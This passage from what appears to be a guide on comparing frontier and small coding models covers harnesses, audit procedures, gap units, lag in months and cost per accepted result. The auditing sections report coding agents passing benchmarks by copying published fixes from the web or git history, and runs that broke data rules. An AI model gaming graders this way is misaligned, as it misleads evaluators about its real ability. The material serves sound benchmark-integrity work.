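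### What this means for a gap measured in one harness

Liu and Han's results show the gap between Opus 5.5 and Qwen3.8-27B in three established harnesses. The figures for hard tasks are averages over all runs. Those for easier tasks are approximate because they compare Opus 5.5 on 391 tasks with Qwen3.8-27B on about 445.

| Harness | Gap on hard tasks | Gap on easier tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | 36 points | 17 points |
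| mini-SWE-agent | 43 points | 14 points |
| OpenCode | 50 points | 23 points |

Opus 5.5 leads by a wide margin in every case, but a gap measured in only one of these harnesses could be off by 10 points or more. The gap is smallest in Claude Code on the hard tasks but in mini-SWE-agent on the easier ones.

Giving each model its best harness leaves a gap of about 40 points on the hard tasks and 16 on the easier ones. A good harness therefore recovers some of the points lost with a bad one, but most of the gap remains. Both models' scores in this comparison are slightly too high, because the best harness was chosen after the scores were known. Yao and colleagues avoided this problem by choosing a harness for each model on one set of tasks and testing the choice on another. Compared with using a single harness for all ten models, choosing one for each model raised the share of tasks with full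 credit by less than 3 points and hardly changed the average score.

A team that has already chosen a harness should use the gap measured in that harness, even if the small model would do better in another. A team that can still choose should try the small model in two or three harnesses, on tasks it won't use for the final comparison. If one score is far below the others, it's worth finding out why before blaming the model, because raising a reply limit or correcting a tool format costs much less than switching to a frontier model.

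## Checking runs before counting them

A benchmark can record a pass when the agent copied somebody else's fix, or a failure when a server crashed before the agent had done anything. If such errors affect one model more than the other, they distort the measured gap between the models, and extra runs won't correct the distortion.

In Liu and Han's early runs, the agents had web access, and 71% of trials with DeepSeek and Qwen models (312 of 439) fetched the published fix from GitHub. Claude models did this in only 4 of 445 trials. The DeepSeek and Qwen trials that fetched the fix passed 96% of the time, compared with 71% for those that never used the network. If copying caused the whole difference, it raised these models' overall pass rate by about 18 points, more than the 16-point gap between Qwen3.8-27B and Opus 5.5 on the easier tasks in Claude Code. The real effect could be smaller or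 larger, because agents may have looked up fixes more often for some kinds of task than for others. Liu and Han, who had relied on the prompt to keep agents offline, discarded the results and blocked network access.

### Copied fixes can move the gap either way

Copying made the smaller models look better in that case, but it can also inflate a frontier model's score. Jain's *Reward hacking is swamping model intelligence gains* describes tests at Cursor, which makes a coding tool and its own model, Composer 2.5. A language model read 731 trials of Claude Opus 4.8 at maximum effort on SWE-bench Pro. The agent had found the fix on the web in 57% of them, and in another 9% it had found the fix in the project's git history, which in these copies included changes made after the bug report. Cursor then removed the history, cut off most of the network and ran the tests again.

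*SWE-Bench Pro Verified* (2026) made a similar comparison for two large open-weight models. The leads below are calculated from both sets of scores.

| Benchmark | Comparison | Lead with shortcuts open | Lead with shortcuts blocked |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Pro | Opus 4.8 over Composer 2.5 | 12.4 points | 19.0 points |
| SWE-bench Multilingual | Opus 4.8 over Opus 4.6 | 14.8 points | 6.0 points |
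| SWE-bench Pro | GLM-5.2 over DeepSeek V4 Pro | 28.8 points | 8.2 points |

Blocking the shortcuts widened Opus 4.8's lead over Composer 2.5 but cut its lead over the older Opus 4.6, whose score hardly changed, by more than half. DeepSeek V4 Pro's score also fell by less than a point, while GLM-5.2's fell by 21 points. Knowing that a model is open-weight therefore doesn't help much in predicting how much copying inflated its score.

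A predecessor's behavior is also little help in predicting how often a model will break the rules. *Maintaining Benchmarks Against Increasingly Capable Agents* (Luo, Luu and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 3,810 passing trials and measured the share of tasks on which at least one of a model's passes broke the rules. On SWE-bench Pro, that share rose from 24% for Opus 4.7 to 73% for Fable 5, then fell to 11% for Fable 5.1. For OpenAI's models, it rose from 2% for GPT-5.1 to 68% for GPT-5.6 Sol, then fell to zero for GPT-6 Astra. Network access varied across these runs, so some of the change may come from the setup.

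Luo and colleagues count a violation only if they have evidence that the agent knowingly used a shortcut to affect its grade. They use "unearned" for the wider group of passes that don't demonstrate the intended skill. An evaluator measuring a gap should remove all unearned passes, because an accidental shortcut is no better evidence of skill than a deliberate one.

### Scoring a copied fix as zero

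Artificial Analysis, a company that compares AI models, gives copied answers a score of zero. It checks FrontierCode 2.0 trials with Cognition's software, according to its *Coding Agent Index Methodology*. Agents may use the internet, but a trial automatically gets zero if the agent used the reference solution, opened the developers' original proposal for the change or downloaded the fixed code. When the evidence is weaker, such as a download from a mirror of the project, Claude Opus 5.5 reads the trial and decides. FrontierCode 1.1 also gave zero for unfair internet use, according to Epoch AI.

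On Terminal-Bench 4.1, Claude Sonnet 5 reads every passing trial to check whether the agent broke the rules. Agents may install packages and read documentation. A trial still passes if the agent searches for the solution, fails to find it, and then works out the answer itself. Artificial Analysis' *Coding Agent Benchmarks* reports how often each agent lost a pass for breaking the rules, so readers can distinguish these failures from weak coding.

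Scoring copied fixes as zero can understate a model's coding ability. Opus 4.8 passed 87.1% of SWE-bench Pro in Cursor's original test, and 63% of those passes came from copied fixes. Scoring them as zero would have left it with about 32%, behind much weaker models. When Cursor blocked the shortcuts and reran the tasks, the model scored 73.0%, about 40 points higher, so it could evidently fix most of the bugs it had looked up. A zero is useful for measuring whether an agent follows rules, but a study of coding ability should block the shortcut and rerun the tasks.

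### When the best scores break the rules

Rule-breaking can change the best result a lot while hardly affecting the average. In Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka's repeated runs of the flight-delay task, 10 of the 312 runs with the two Flash models broke the data rules. Five trained on labelled flights that the rules reserved for checking results. The other five calculated features from the whole batch of flights they were predicting, although the rules required them to predict each flight independently of the others. These ten runs included the seven highest scores.

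| Runs removed | Runs left | Best score | Spread between configurations' averages |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 312 | 0.8293 | 0.0098 |
| Trained on reserved labels | 307 | 0.8036 | 0.0098 |
| Used the whole batch | 307 | 0.8293 | 0.0095 |
| Both kinds | 302 | 0.7695 | 0.0095 |

A team that kept the highest-scoring program would have picked one that broke the rules. None of the ten runs had access to the hidden flights used for scoring, so the extra training data may really have improved some programs, but it would still be unfair to compare those programs with ones from runs that followed the rules.

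With every run counted, Hermes had the highest average of the three harnesses with both models. Without the rule-breaking runs, OpenCode led with GLM-5.3 Flash and pi led with DeepSeek 4.1 Flash. Neither order is reliable, because the averages are so close that a small change can reorder the harnesses.

### Counting refusals

Some runs fail because the model refuses the task. *Agents on Rails* (Kryukov and Petrov, 2026) reports that Claude Fable 5 refused a task worded like a security report and so failed all three attempts. With those attempts included, it passed 57 of 63 trials (90%), the same number as the open-weight Kimi K3 and one fewer than Claude Opus 5. Without them, it passed 57 of 60 (95%).

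Kryukov and Petrov suggest that Fable 5 might have led without the task it refused, but Opus 5's 92% still includes that task. Dropping it for both models would put Fable 5 ahead only if Opus 5 had passed at least two of its three attempts at the task. If the task were also dropped for Kimi K3, Fable 5's lead over that model would be between zero and 5 points, depending on how many of the three attempts Kimi K3 had passed.

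A company whose programmers do security work should include refusals in its results. A study of models' ability can instead turn off the filters that cause refusals, as CAISI did, or drop any refused task for every model.

Artificial Analysis treats refusals by the provider and by the model differently. If the provider's safety system blocks a trial, Artificial Analysis reruns it up to ten times, though a user may not retry that often. If the model refuses and the trial ends, the trial scores zero. Sometimes the agent switches to another model, often a weaker one, and Artificial Analysis scores the finished work as usual. Counting that work makes sense when comparing products, but a study of one model should leave out work that another model finished.

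Artificial Analysis also publishes how often refusals ended a trial. Readers can use this rate to work out the most that refusals could have lowered a model's score, because a model blocked in 2% of trials can have lost at most 2 points.

### Crashes and limits

Liu and Han count trials that reach a step, time or text limit. They leave out only trials lost to infrastructure faults, at most three per run in their first round. With so few missing, an evaluator can calculate the best and worst cases. In the run where Qwen3.8-27B passed 19 of 43 hard tasks (44%), the rate would be 42% if the two lost trials had both failed and 47% if both had passed.

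Some crashes happen every time a configuration is run. In Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka's initial study, three Codex runs never started because the hosting service rejected the format of the requests. The original program was still in place, so a careless evaluator could have scored it as the agent's work. A user of that configuration would hit the same fault, so it counts against the configuration, but it isn't evidence that the model programs badly.

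Dropping trials that hit a limit usually inflates a model's pass rate, because models tend to hit limits on tasks they find hard. Qwen3.8-27B overflowed its context window on 11 hard tasks in mini-SWE-agent, and leaving those out would raise its pass rate from 38% to 50%. If it had instead passed the three that it solved in another harness and failed the other eight, its rate would have been 44%.

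The right treatment depends on what the evaluator wants to know.

| What happened | Choosing an agent | Studying a model's ability |
|---|---|---|
| The agent copied a published fix | Block access and rerun, since a new bug has no published fix | Block access and rerun |
| The model refused | Count a failure if real work would trigger refusals too | Switch filters off, or drop the task for every model |
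| Another model finished the task | Count the result | Leave it out |
| The evaluator's server crashed | Rerun | Rerun |
| The model and harness couldn't connect | Count a failure | Fix the connection and rerun |
| The trial reached a limit | Count a failure if the limit matches real use | Raise the limit and rerun |

### How one rule changes the gap

Suppose a frontier model and a smaller model each attempt 100 tasks, with these invented results:

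| Outcome | Frontier model | Smaller model |
|---|---|---|
| Solved the task itself | 74 | 52 |
| Passed by copying a fix | 4 | 12 |
| Refused | 8 | 1 |
| Stopped at the time limit | 2 | 12 |
| Submitted wrong code | 12 | 23 |

The same 200 trials give four different gaps:

| Rule | Frontier model | Smaller model | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Count every pass | 78% | 64% | 14 points |
| Score copied fixes as failures | 74% | 52% | 22 points |
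| Also drop refusals | 80% | 53% | 28 points |
| Drop time-limit trials instead of refusals | 76% | 59% | 16 points |

Excluding refusals raises the frontier model's measured reliability, while excluding trials that hit the time limit raises the smaller model's. Someone could double or halve the gap just by choosing the exclusion rule after seeing the results.

### How far to trust an automated audit

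Reading every trial takes a long time, so most audits begin with software. *EvilGenie* (Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld, 2025) found that language models were highly effective at detecting clear cases of rule-breaking. Luo and colleagues have one language model classify each pass and a second challenge the verdict. If the two disagree, another model decides. Two of the researchers also labelled 39 trials by hand. They agreed on 31, and the automated verdict matched theirs on all 31. They disagreed on the other eight, so some cases are unclear even to people who know the rules well.

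Simple checks can flag valid runs and miss invalid ones. Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka considered flagging any run whose score on the flights it could check was much higher than its hidden score. That would have removed two runs that followed the rules and missed two that had trained on reserved labels. Instead, they traced how each program used labels and batch statistics, then read every hit and found that seven were not violations. NIST also had people confirm every case of cheating that its software detected, but warns that the software may have missed others.

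Fixing one shortcut may leave others open. In *Through the looking glass of benchmark hacking*, Adams, Patankar and Martin describe a model in training at the AI company Poolside whose SWE-bench Pro score jumped by 20% over a weekend because it had found the answers in the git history. More shortcuts turned up after the team removed those answers. Luo and colleagues found that a repair could stop an agent from repeating its recorded shortcut but leave the same answer reachable another way, so they test each repair with new attempts as well as the recorded one.

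### An audit procedure

1. Before seeing any scores, decide which shortcuts are forbidden and how to treat refusals, crashes and limits.
2. Block all network access except to the model and any packages the task needs. Make sure the later git history is gone. Check installed software too. In one Cursor trial, the agent tried to reproduce a bug in a program called jq, but the installed copy already had the fix. The agent realised that somebody had solved the problem and started looking for the answer.
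3. Search every trial by both models for downloaded fixes, old commits and edits to tests. If the task involves training a model, trace where the labels go.
4. Have a language model read every passing trial without knowing which agent produced it.
5. Read every flagged trial yourself, along with a random sample of the others. If an outside team submitted the results, let it dispute your findings, as Terminal-Bench's *leaderboard integrity update* promises to do.
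6. Sort the failures into wrong code, refusals, crashes and limits, and rerun any trial that your own equipment spoiled.
7. If you find a shortcut, close it and run the affected tasks again with both models, even if only one of them used it.
8. Publish the number of trials in each category and the gap under each reasonable rule, with the rule you chose in advance as the main result.

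## Stating the size of the gap

After dealing with invalid runs, an evaluator has a count of passes and failures for each model. The evaluator could use the same counts to report that a smaller model is 16 percentage points behind, that it fails four times as often, or that it has about a fifth of the odds of success. Some people want the gap in months or dollars, which requires assumptions beyond the counts.

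### One set of results in four units

The table uses the results for Opus 5.5 and Qwen3.8-27B in Claude Code from Liu and Han's comparison of harnesses. The figures for hard tasks combine three runs of Opus 5.5 and two of Qwen3.8-27B. The gaps are calculated from the counts.

| | 45 hard tasks | About 447 easier tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Opus 5.5 passes | 109 of 135 (80.7%) | 422 of 447 (94.4%) |
| Qwen3.8-27B passes | 39 of 88 (44.3%) | 347 of 444 (78.2%) |
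| Difference | 36 points | 16 points |
| Ratio of pass rates | 1.8 | 1.2 |
| Ratio of error rates | 2.9 | 3.9 |
| Odds ratio | 5.3 | 4.7 |

The models' totals differ slightly because Qwen3.8-27B lost two hard trials and three easier ones to infrastructure faults, which hardly affects its pass rates. Opus 5.5's 135 hard trials cover only 45 different tasks, so the figures in the hard column are much less certain than they would be with 135 different tasks.

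The gap is easiest to use when stated in percentage points, because it is then the number of extra failures per 100 tasks. A team that switched from Opus 5.5 to Qwen3.8-27B would get about one extra failure for every six easier tasks, and more than one for every three hard ones. But the difference in points doesn't show how reliable either model is. A 16-point gap could be between 94% and 78%, where the weaker model fails almost four times as often, or between 50% and 34%, where it fails 1.3 times as often.

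The ratio of pass rates makes the gap look smallest. Qwen3.8-27B, which runs on a gaming card, solves 83% as many of the easier tasks as Opus 5.5. Comparing failures makes the gap look larger, because Opus 5.5 has 74% fewer of them in the same trials.

The ratio of error rates matters to anyone who has to deal with the failures, but it is unstable when the better model rarely fails. If Opus 5.5 had failed five more of the 447 easier tasks, the ratio would have fallen from 3.9 to 3.3, and if it had failed five fewer, the ratio would have risen to 4.9. The difference between the error rates would have changed by only about one percentage point either way. On very hard tasks, where both models fail nearly everything, the ratio stays close to 1.

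The odds ratio compares successes per failure:

odds ratio = [p₁ / (1 − p₁)] / [p₂ / (1 − p₂)]

On the easier tasks, Opus 5.5 had 422 successes and 25 failures, or 16.9 successes per failure. Qwen3.8-27B had 3.6 successes per failure, so the odds ratio is 4.7. The odds ratio equals the ratio of pass rates multiplied by the ratio of error rates, so it is always the largest of the three. Opus 5.5 is only 1.2 times as likely to solve one of these tasks, though people often misread an odds ratio of 4.7 as meaning 4.7 times as likely.

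### Which unit carries over to other tasks

Evaluators use odds ratios despite this risk because they hope the ratio will stay about the same when the tasks get easier or harder. The two task sets allow a rough check. Suppose an evaluator knew both models' results on the hard tasks but only Qwen3.8-27B's on the easier ones, and wanted to predict Opus 5.5's score there. Adding the 36-point gap on the hard tasks to Qwen3.8-27B's 78% would give an impossible 115%. Using the ratio of error rates from the hard tasks would give 92.4%, and using the odds ratio would give 95.0%. Opus 5.5 actually scored 94.4%.

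Results from the other two harnesses don't support the odds ratio, although this result looks like good evidence for it. These ratios are calculated from Liu and Han's results in the same way, except that Opus 5.5's scores on the easier tasks in mini-SWE-agent and OpenCode cover 391 tasks.

| Harness | Odds ratio, hard | Odds ratio, easier | Error ratio, hard | Error ratio, easier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
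| Claude Code | 5.3 | 4.7 | 2.9 | 3.9 |
| mini-SWE-agent | 7.3 | 3.5 | 3.4 | 3.0 |
| OpenCode | 10.2 | 6.0 | 4.2 | 4.5 |

In mini-SWE-agent, the odds ratio on easier tasks is half what it is on hard ones, while the ratio of error rates barely changes. These estimates are imprecise because there are only 45 hard tasks. The true odds ratio for hard tasks in Claude Code could plausibly be anywhere from about 2 to 14, so its close match with the ratio for easier tasks is partly luck. These results can't show which of the two ratios is steadier, but they do show that a difference in points doesn't carry over between easier and hard tasks.

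Publishing the four counts for each kind of task is safest, because readers can calculate any of these units from them. If a report says only that one model fails 3.9 times as often as another, readers can't recover the pass rates.

### CAISI's ability scale

The formula that CAISI uses to combine its benchmarks comes from item response theory, which psychologists developed to score exams when students answer questions of different difficulty. CAISI treats models as students and benchmark tasks as questions. For a model with ability θ and a task of difficulty δ, the formula sets the logarithm of the odds of success to the difference between the two:

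ln[p / (1 − p)] = θ − δ

When two models attempt the same task, subtracting one equation from the other removes δ. The difference in log odds is θ₁ − θ₂, and the odds ratio is e^(θ₁ − θ₂) whatever the difficulty. This is why CAISI can compare two models that were run on partly different benchmarks, as long as enough other models link the benchmarks. It estimated the abilities of 35 models from 16 benchmarks, giving equal weight to each of five domains.

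CAISI then stretches θ into a scale like the Elo ratings used in chess. In May 2026 GPT-5.5 scored 1260 and DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 800, a gap of 460 points. A gap of 400 points means ten times the odds, according to CAISI's July report, so GPT-5.5's advantage is

10^(460 / 400) ≈ 14 times the odds

The May report describes every 200 points as tripling the odds, which would give an advantage of about 12.5 times. The discrepancy comes from rounding, because the exact factor is 3.16. The uncertainty in the scores matters more, since each has a 95% interval of plus or minus 28 points. If the errors are independent, the advantage could be anywhere from 11 to 18 times.

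| If DeepSeek V4 Pro's chance on a task is | GPT-5.5's chance is |
|---|---|
| 1% | 12% |
| 10% | 61% |
| 50% | 93% |
| 90% | 99% |

This estimate may look like a mistake next to the benchmark scores behind it. On SWE-bench Verified, the odds ratio between the two models' pass rates is only about 1.5. It isn't much above 5 on any of CAISI's nine benchmarks except one mathematics test, where it is infinite because GPT-5.5 got everything right.

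Averaging can explain much of this. Suppose half of a benchmark's tasks are easy and half are hard, and the weaker model solves each easy task 90% of the time and each hard task 10% of the time. Its overall pass rate is 50%. If the stronger model has 14 times the odds of solving each task, it solves the easy tasks 99% of the time and the hard ones 61% of the time, for an overall pass rate of 80%. The odds ratio between 80% and 50% is only 4. The overall pass rates hide most of the 14-fold advantage on each task because the weaker model's pass rate on the easy half is already 90%, so the stronger model can lead by at most 10 percentage points there.

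Opus 5.5's fivefold advantage over Qwen3.8-27B therefore can't be compared with GPT-5.5's 14-fold advantage over DeepSeek V4 Pro. The fivefold figure comes from overall pass rates. Agents' failures concentrate on particular tasks, so the advantage on a typical task is probably larger.

The 14-fold figure has two weaknesses as a measure of coding agents. Software engineering has only a fifth of the weight, and the rest comes from cybersecurity, science, mathematics and abstract reasoning. A single ability score also can't show when the ranking of two models changes with the task. Opus 4.8, for example, beat GPT-5.5 at repairing bugs but lost to it at translating programs.

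### Measuring the gap in months

The gap can also be stated without odds, as a lag, which is the time since a closed model first reached an open-weight model's current score. On December 3, 2026, Raschka found that Kimi K3.1 Pro scored 337 on the Artificial Analysis Progress Index, which is designed for comparing models over time. Claude Fable 5.1 had reached that score 93 days earlier. Amazon's Ergo scored 323, which Claude Fable 5 had reached 177 days earlier.

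A lag grows by a day every day until someone releases a better open-weight model. When Moonshot released the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro on November 4, the lag was 64 days. By December 3 it was 93 days, although the model hadn't changed.

These are the main estimates of overall lag from 2026:

| Source | Open-weight model | Lag |
|---|---|---|
| CAISI, May | DeepSeek V4 Pro | About 8 months |
| CAISI, July | GLM-5.2 | About 6 months |
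| Epoch AI, January to May | The best available on each day | 4 months on average |
| Raschka, December | Kimi K3.1 Pro | 93 days |
| Raschka, December | Ergo | 177 days |

In the table, the estimated lag of open-weight models falls from eight months to three. Some of that drop may be real, but the estimates also use different tests and definitions of catching up.

The size of the gap depends heavily on the choice of tests. Across 17 benchmarks in the first half of 2026, open-weight models were 8 to 10 months behind closed models on private tests and 4 to 6 months behind on public ones. The lag is measured as the time between a closed model first reaching a particular score, such as 60%, and an open-weight model reaching it. CAISI's set includes two benchmarks that were not fully public, which may be one reason its estimate for DeepSeek V4 Pro is at the long end. On the tests in DeepSeek's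 own report, the model was only about two months behind.

The rule for deciding that a model has caught up matters nearly as much. Epoch AI uses its own index, which combines many benchmarks, and counts an open-weight model as level with a closed one unless the closed model is significantly better. The average lag is four months under this rule, but would be six if the open-weight model's estimated score had to be higher. The choice of rule makes this much difference because the scores are uncertain. For example, Kimi K2.6 scored 151.6 in Epoch AI's data, with an interval from 148 to 159. That interval contains the estimated scores of both GPT-5, from August 2025, and GPT-5.5, from April 2026.

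Estimates of a single model's lag can differ widely, as they do for GLM-5.2. CAISI found it similar to GPT-5.2, which was six months older. *How far behind is open-source AI?* (2026) reports that it matched GPT-5.4, which was only 3.4 months older, on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index. *Are Open Models Catching Up?* (Cloutier, Kan and colleagues, 2026) also found a lag of six months, but by measuring how long selected notable closed models stayed ahead of every open-weight model. GLM-5.2 was the first open-weight model to pass GPT-5.2 on its tests, but it could also have matched a newer closed model.

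Lag also varies by subject. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* estimated in October that GLM-5.3 was 6 to 7 months behind in cybersecurity. CAISI had placed GLM-5.2's cybersecurity skills level with those of Opus 4.6, which is only four months older than GLM-5.2, so estimates differ even within one subject. None of these estimates is for coding agents alone.

### What a lag leaves out

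A lag in months depends on both the gap in scores and how fast closed models are improving. Epoch AI's four-month lag corresponded to a gap of 8 points on its index, about the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. An 8-point gap is a four-month lag if closed models gain two points a month, but the same gap would eventually become an eight-month lag if they slowed to one point a month.

Release dates are also an imperfect basis for measuring the lag, because laboratories hold models back for testing. Cloutier and colleagues estimate that if Anthropic finished training Mythos, the model behind Fable 5, in mid-February, 114 days passed before Fable 5 came out. Counting from that date would increase Ergo's lag from 177 days to 291. This would overstate the lag, since Amazon must also have finished training Ergo before releasing its weights, but it shows how much a lag can depend on when developers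 choose to release their models.

A short lag doesn't guarantee that people will find the models equally useful. Cloutier and colleagues preferred Fable 5 for daily work, even though Kimi K3 scored higher on their combined benchmarks. They attribute part of this preference to Anthropic's products. They also think public benchmarks are an imperfect guide to real work, partly because developers can train on similar tasks.

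For a company choosing a coding agent, the bigger problem is that a lag in months can't be converted into a number of extra failures. A model that is six months behind could fail 5 more tasks out of 100, or 30 more. Lag is much more useful to people who worry about misuse.

### The lag for a single graphics card

The estimates above are all for the largest open-weight models. The latest systematic estimate for models that fit on one consumer graphics card is from August 2025, when Epoch AI found that they matched frontier models from 6 to 12 months earlier. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, a dated list of its work on the subject, includes no newer estimate for models of this size.

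The estimate compares trends in the best scores over time. The average lag was 6.3 months on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index and a little over 7 months on two sets of exam questions, but 12.4 months on LM Arena, where people vote for the better of two answers. Epoch AI warns that the real lag may be longer because developers of small models are more likely to tune them for particular benchmarks. The longer lag on LM Arena is consistent with this, since training on exam questions shouldn't help a model win many more votes.

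The estimate also assumes that the card holds only 8,000 tokens of context. That is enough for a short conversation but not for most coding agents. Claude Code's instructions and tool descriptions take up more than 16,000 tokens before the model has read any code. A longer context needs more memory, which leaves less for the model's parameters, so an agent on the same card might have to use a smaller model than the ones Epoch AI compared.

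Epoch AI's 2026 data allow a rough update. Qwen 3.5 Flash, a hosted version of a 35-billion-parameter model, came out in February 2026. At 4 bits per parameter, a model of that size fits within Epoch AI's limit for an RTX 5090, a top gaming card. It scored 144.9 on Epoch AI's index, and OpenAI's o3 had scored 147.3 in April 2025. By the strict rule, the small model was at least ten months behind at release, compared with an average of six months for the best open-weight models of any size. This is only one model with a wide interval (141 to 151), and the downloadable version may not perform exactly like the hosted one, but the result suggests that the lag for a single card was still closer to a year than to three months.

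Other recent figures are harder to use. *Two Years of Local AI on a Laptop* (2026) reports that the best model that could run on a laptop with 128 gigabytes of memory rose from 10 to 47 on the Artificial Analysis index between May 2024 and May 2026, and calls this a doubling of intelligence every 10.7 months. But a model that scores 40 isn't twice as intelligent as one that scores 20. The ratio between scores depends on which tests are in the index, and would have been much smaller if the tests had included more easy questions. The rise also doesn't show how far the frontier moved in the same two years.

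Osman (2026), in *The Desktop Frontier*, forecasts that a single RTX 5090 will run a model as capable as GLM-5.2 in roughly 18 months. If he and CAISI, which found GLM-5.2 level with GPT-5.2, are both right, a single card will run a model at GPT-5.2's level about two years after GPT-5.2 came out. That lag is far longer than the one Epoch AI measured, but it rests on one person's forecast, which doesn't rule out small models reaching that level sooner.

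### Cost per accepted result

A company usually cares less about either ratios or months than about what it pays for work it can use. The simplest estimate is

cost per accepted result = (cost of an attempt + cost of reviewing it) / pass rate

A company pays to run and review every attempt an agent makes, but it can use only the attempts that pass. On the hard tasks, a trial of Opus 5.5 in Claude Code cost $0.42 on average. At an 80% pass rate, that is just over 50 cents per solved task, excluding review. A programmer paid $60 an hour earns that much in about half a minute, so the cost of review can easily determine which model is cheaper.

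Suppose a small model costs $0.10 per attempt and passes 78% of the time, and a frontier model costs $0.50 and passes 94%. The prices are invented, but the pass rates are close to those of Qwen3.8-27B and Opus 5.5 on the easier tasks. A programmer's review takes ten minutes and costs $10.

| | Small model | Frontier model |
|---|---|---|
| Cost of an attempt | $0.10 | $0.50 |
| Pass rate | 78% | 94% |
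| Cost per accepted result, free automatic check | $0.13 | $0.53 |
| Cost per accepted result, $10 review | $12.95 | $11.17 |

When checking is free, the small model costs about a quarter as much as the frontier model. With a human reviewer, it costs $1.78 more per accepted result because the reviewer spends time on its extra failures. The two models cost the same when a review costs $1.85, which pays for less than two minutes of the programmer's time. With the same prices but the pass rates from the hard tasks, the break-even review cost falls to about 39 cents. At $10 per review, an accepted result on those tasks costs about $23 with the small model and $13 with the frontier model.

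The example makes several assumptions:

- The reviewer accepts every correct fix and rejects every wrong one.
- A review takes the same time whichever model wrote the fix and whether or not it is right.
- A rejected attempt costs nothing beyond the attempt and the review.
- The company either tries again with the same chance of success or simply drops the task.

The last assumption is the least realistic. An agent that fails a task once will often fail it again, so retrying may only add to the bill, and most companies can't drop a fifth of their bug reports. Suppose instead that a programmer takes over after one failed attempt and needs an hour, which costs $60. With free automatic checks, 100 tasks would cost $1,330 with the small model, almost all of it for the 22 tasks left to the programmer, and $410 with the frontier model. The small model would be cheaper only if fixing a failure by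 hand cost less than $2.50.

The small model is therefore best suited to work where an automatic check is reliable and a failed attempt can be discarded with little harm. Speeding up a program is a good example, because a benchmark can measure the result and the old version still works if the attempt fails. Fixing bugs that customers report is a much worse fit.

Reviewers also accept some bad fixes. If the programmer in the example accepts one in five of them, about 5.3% of the small model's accepted work will be faulty, compared with 1.3% of the frontier model's. The formula counts those faulty fixes as accepted results, so a careless reviewer makes both models look cheaper, especially the small one.

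Some published cost comparisons leave out failures. CAISI compared DeepSeek V4 Pro with GPT-5.4 mini only on tasks that both models solved, and found that DeepSeek V4 Pro ranged from 53% cheaper to 41% more expensive, depending on the benchmark. This is a fair way to compare the cost of the same successful work, but the result would be the same however much a model's failed attempts cost. A buyer should therefore divide the total bill, including failures, by the number of usable results.

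## Why informal comparisons disagree

Most developers choose a model without running a proper benchmark. They try one prompt on two models, judge by how a week of work went, keep a few test tasks of their own, or look at a screenshot of a leaderboard. Two careful people using these methods can reach opposite conclusions, especially about successive generations of the same model.

### Opus 5 and Opus 5.5

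Liu and Han ran Opus 5 and Opus 5.5 three times each in Claude Code on their 45 hard tasks. Opus 5 passed 36, 35 and 35 tasks, and Opus 5.5 passed 36, 37 and 36. Opus 5.5 leads by 2.2 percentage points, or an average of one task per run. The two models ran in different releases of Claude Code, so even this small difference might not be due to the model.

If the true difference is 2.2 points, an evaluator would need more than 3,000 tasks for an 80% chance of detecting it, according to Wang's approximation for paired comparisons. The true difference could be larger, because both models pass nearly as many of these tasks as any configuration has.

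A few tries are not enough to rank the two models. Suppose they get different results on 13% of tasks, the typical rate for a plain rerun in Liu and Han's study. If 100 people each gave both models five tasks of this kind, about 55 would see a tie, 27 would see Opus 5.5 win and 18 would see Opus 5 win. Even models that clearly differ can rank in the reverse order on a single try, as GLM-5.3 and its Flash version did 28% of the time on the flight-delay task.

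### One prompt on two models

In *Opus and Qwen do a Sokoban*, Rašić (2026) gave Opus 5.5 and a local model, Qwen3.8-Flash-Next, a one-line request to build Sokoban, a puzzle game about pushing boxes. Opus took about 4 minutes and Qwen about 31. GPT-6 Astra then compared the two programs on 30 aspects and gave Opus 77% and Qwen 70%.

The small gap depends heavily on the choice of game. Rašić normally tests models on a strategy game, a Minecraft-like game and a flight simulator, but chose Sokoban because the usual three were too hard for Qwen. When Qwen tried the strategy game, it worked for hours and produced "an unusable mess". Rašić explains this, but someone who repeats only the two percentages will make the models sound nearly equal.

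Rašić's collection of earlier games shows how much one prompt can mislead about generations too. These are the times and costs listed for single attempts in Claude Code at extra-high effort, from Rašić, in *Vibecode Benchmarks*:

| Game | Opus 5 | Opus 5.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Flight simulator | 90 minutes, $24 | 46 minutes, $11 |
| Minecraft-like game | 50 minutes, $19 | 48 minutes, $14 |
| Strategy game | 40 minutes, $21 | 47 minutes, $14 |

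Opus 5.5 was twice as fast on the flight simulator but slightly slower on the strategy game, so two people who each tried only one of these tasks could disagree about which model is faster. Opus 5.5 cost less in all three attempts, so the claim that it is cheaper has better support, though three attempts are still very few.

### Small personal benchmarks

Testing models on several tasks is better than testing them on one, but a single task can still decide the ranking. In *Does the code compile?*, Ivanov (2026) tested five open-weight models on six programming tasks. In the first run, gpt-oss-120b solved all six and looked like the clear winner. But over five runs, it passed 26 of 30 trials, while Qwen3.8-27B passed 28.

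All four of gpt-oss-120b's failures were on the same task, which involved running several jobs at once in Go. Without that task, gpt-oss-120b would have passed 25 of 25 and Qwen3.8-27B 24 of 25. Repeating the runs exposed a weakness that the first run had missed, but whether Qwen3.8-27B is the better model depends on how much of this kind of code the user writes. Ivanov later expanded the set to 36 tasks and corrected the tests for two of them, including one whose tests had contradicted its prompt.

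Yau (2026), in *The Ed-o-meter*, ran 17 models once each on 28 everyday tasks. GLM-5.3 passed all of them, and eight models tied at 96%, failing one task each. Yau recommends GLM-5.3 to anyone who wants a single model, partly because it was cheap. The pass rates alone give little reason to prefer it, since a model that passes 27 of 28 tasks could plausibly have a true pass rate anywhere from 82% to 99%. Yau also had Claude Fable 5 grade answer quality, and it gave its own answers 9.3 out of 10 and those of the other models it graded 8.6 or 8.7. Its answers may have been better, but it shouldn't have been the only one grading them.

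The software that runs a local model can also change between rounds of a home benchmark. *Model Showdown Round 3* replaced its serving software and went from one coding task to twelve. Gemma 4 led the previous round, and Qwen 3.5 won the new one. Because both changes were made together, nobody can tell which one reordered the models.

### What a tie on SvelteBench can show

SvelteBench lists the same score, 93.3%, for Claude Opus 5.5 and a compressed 27-billion-parameter Qwen model running locally. A screenshot of those two rows looks like proof that a model running on a gaming card can replace a frontier model.

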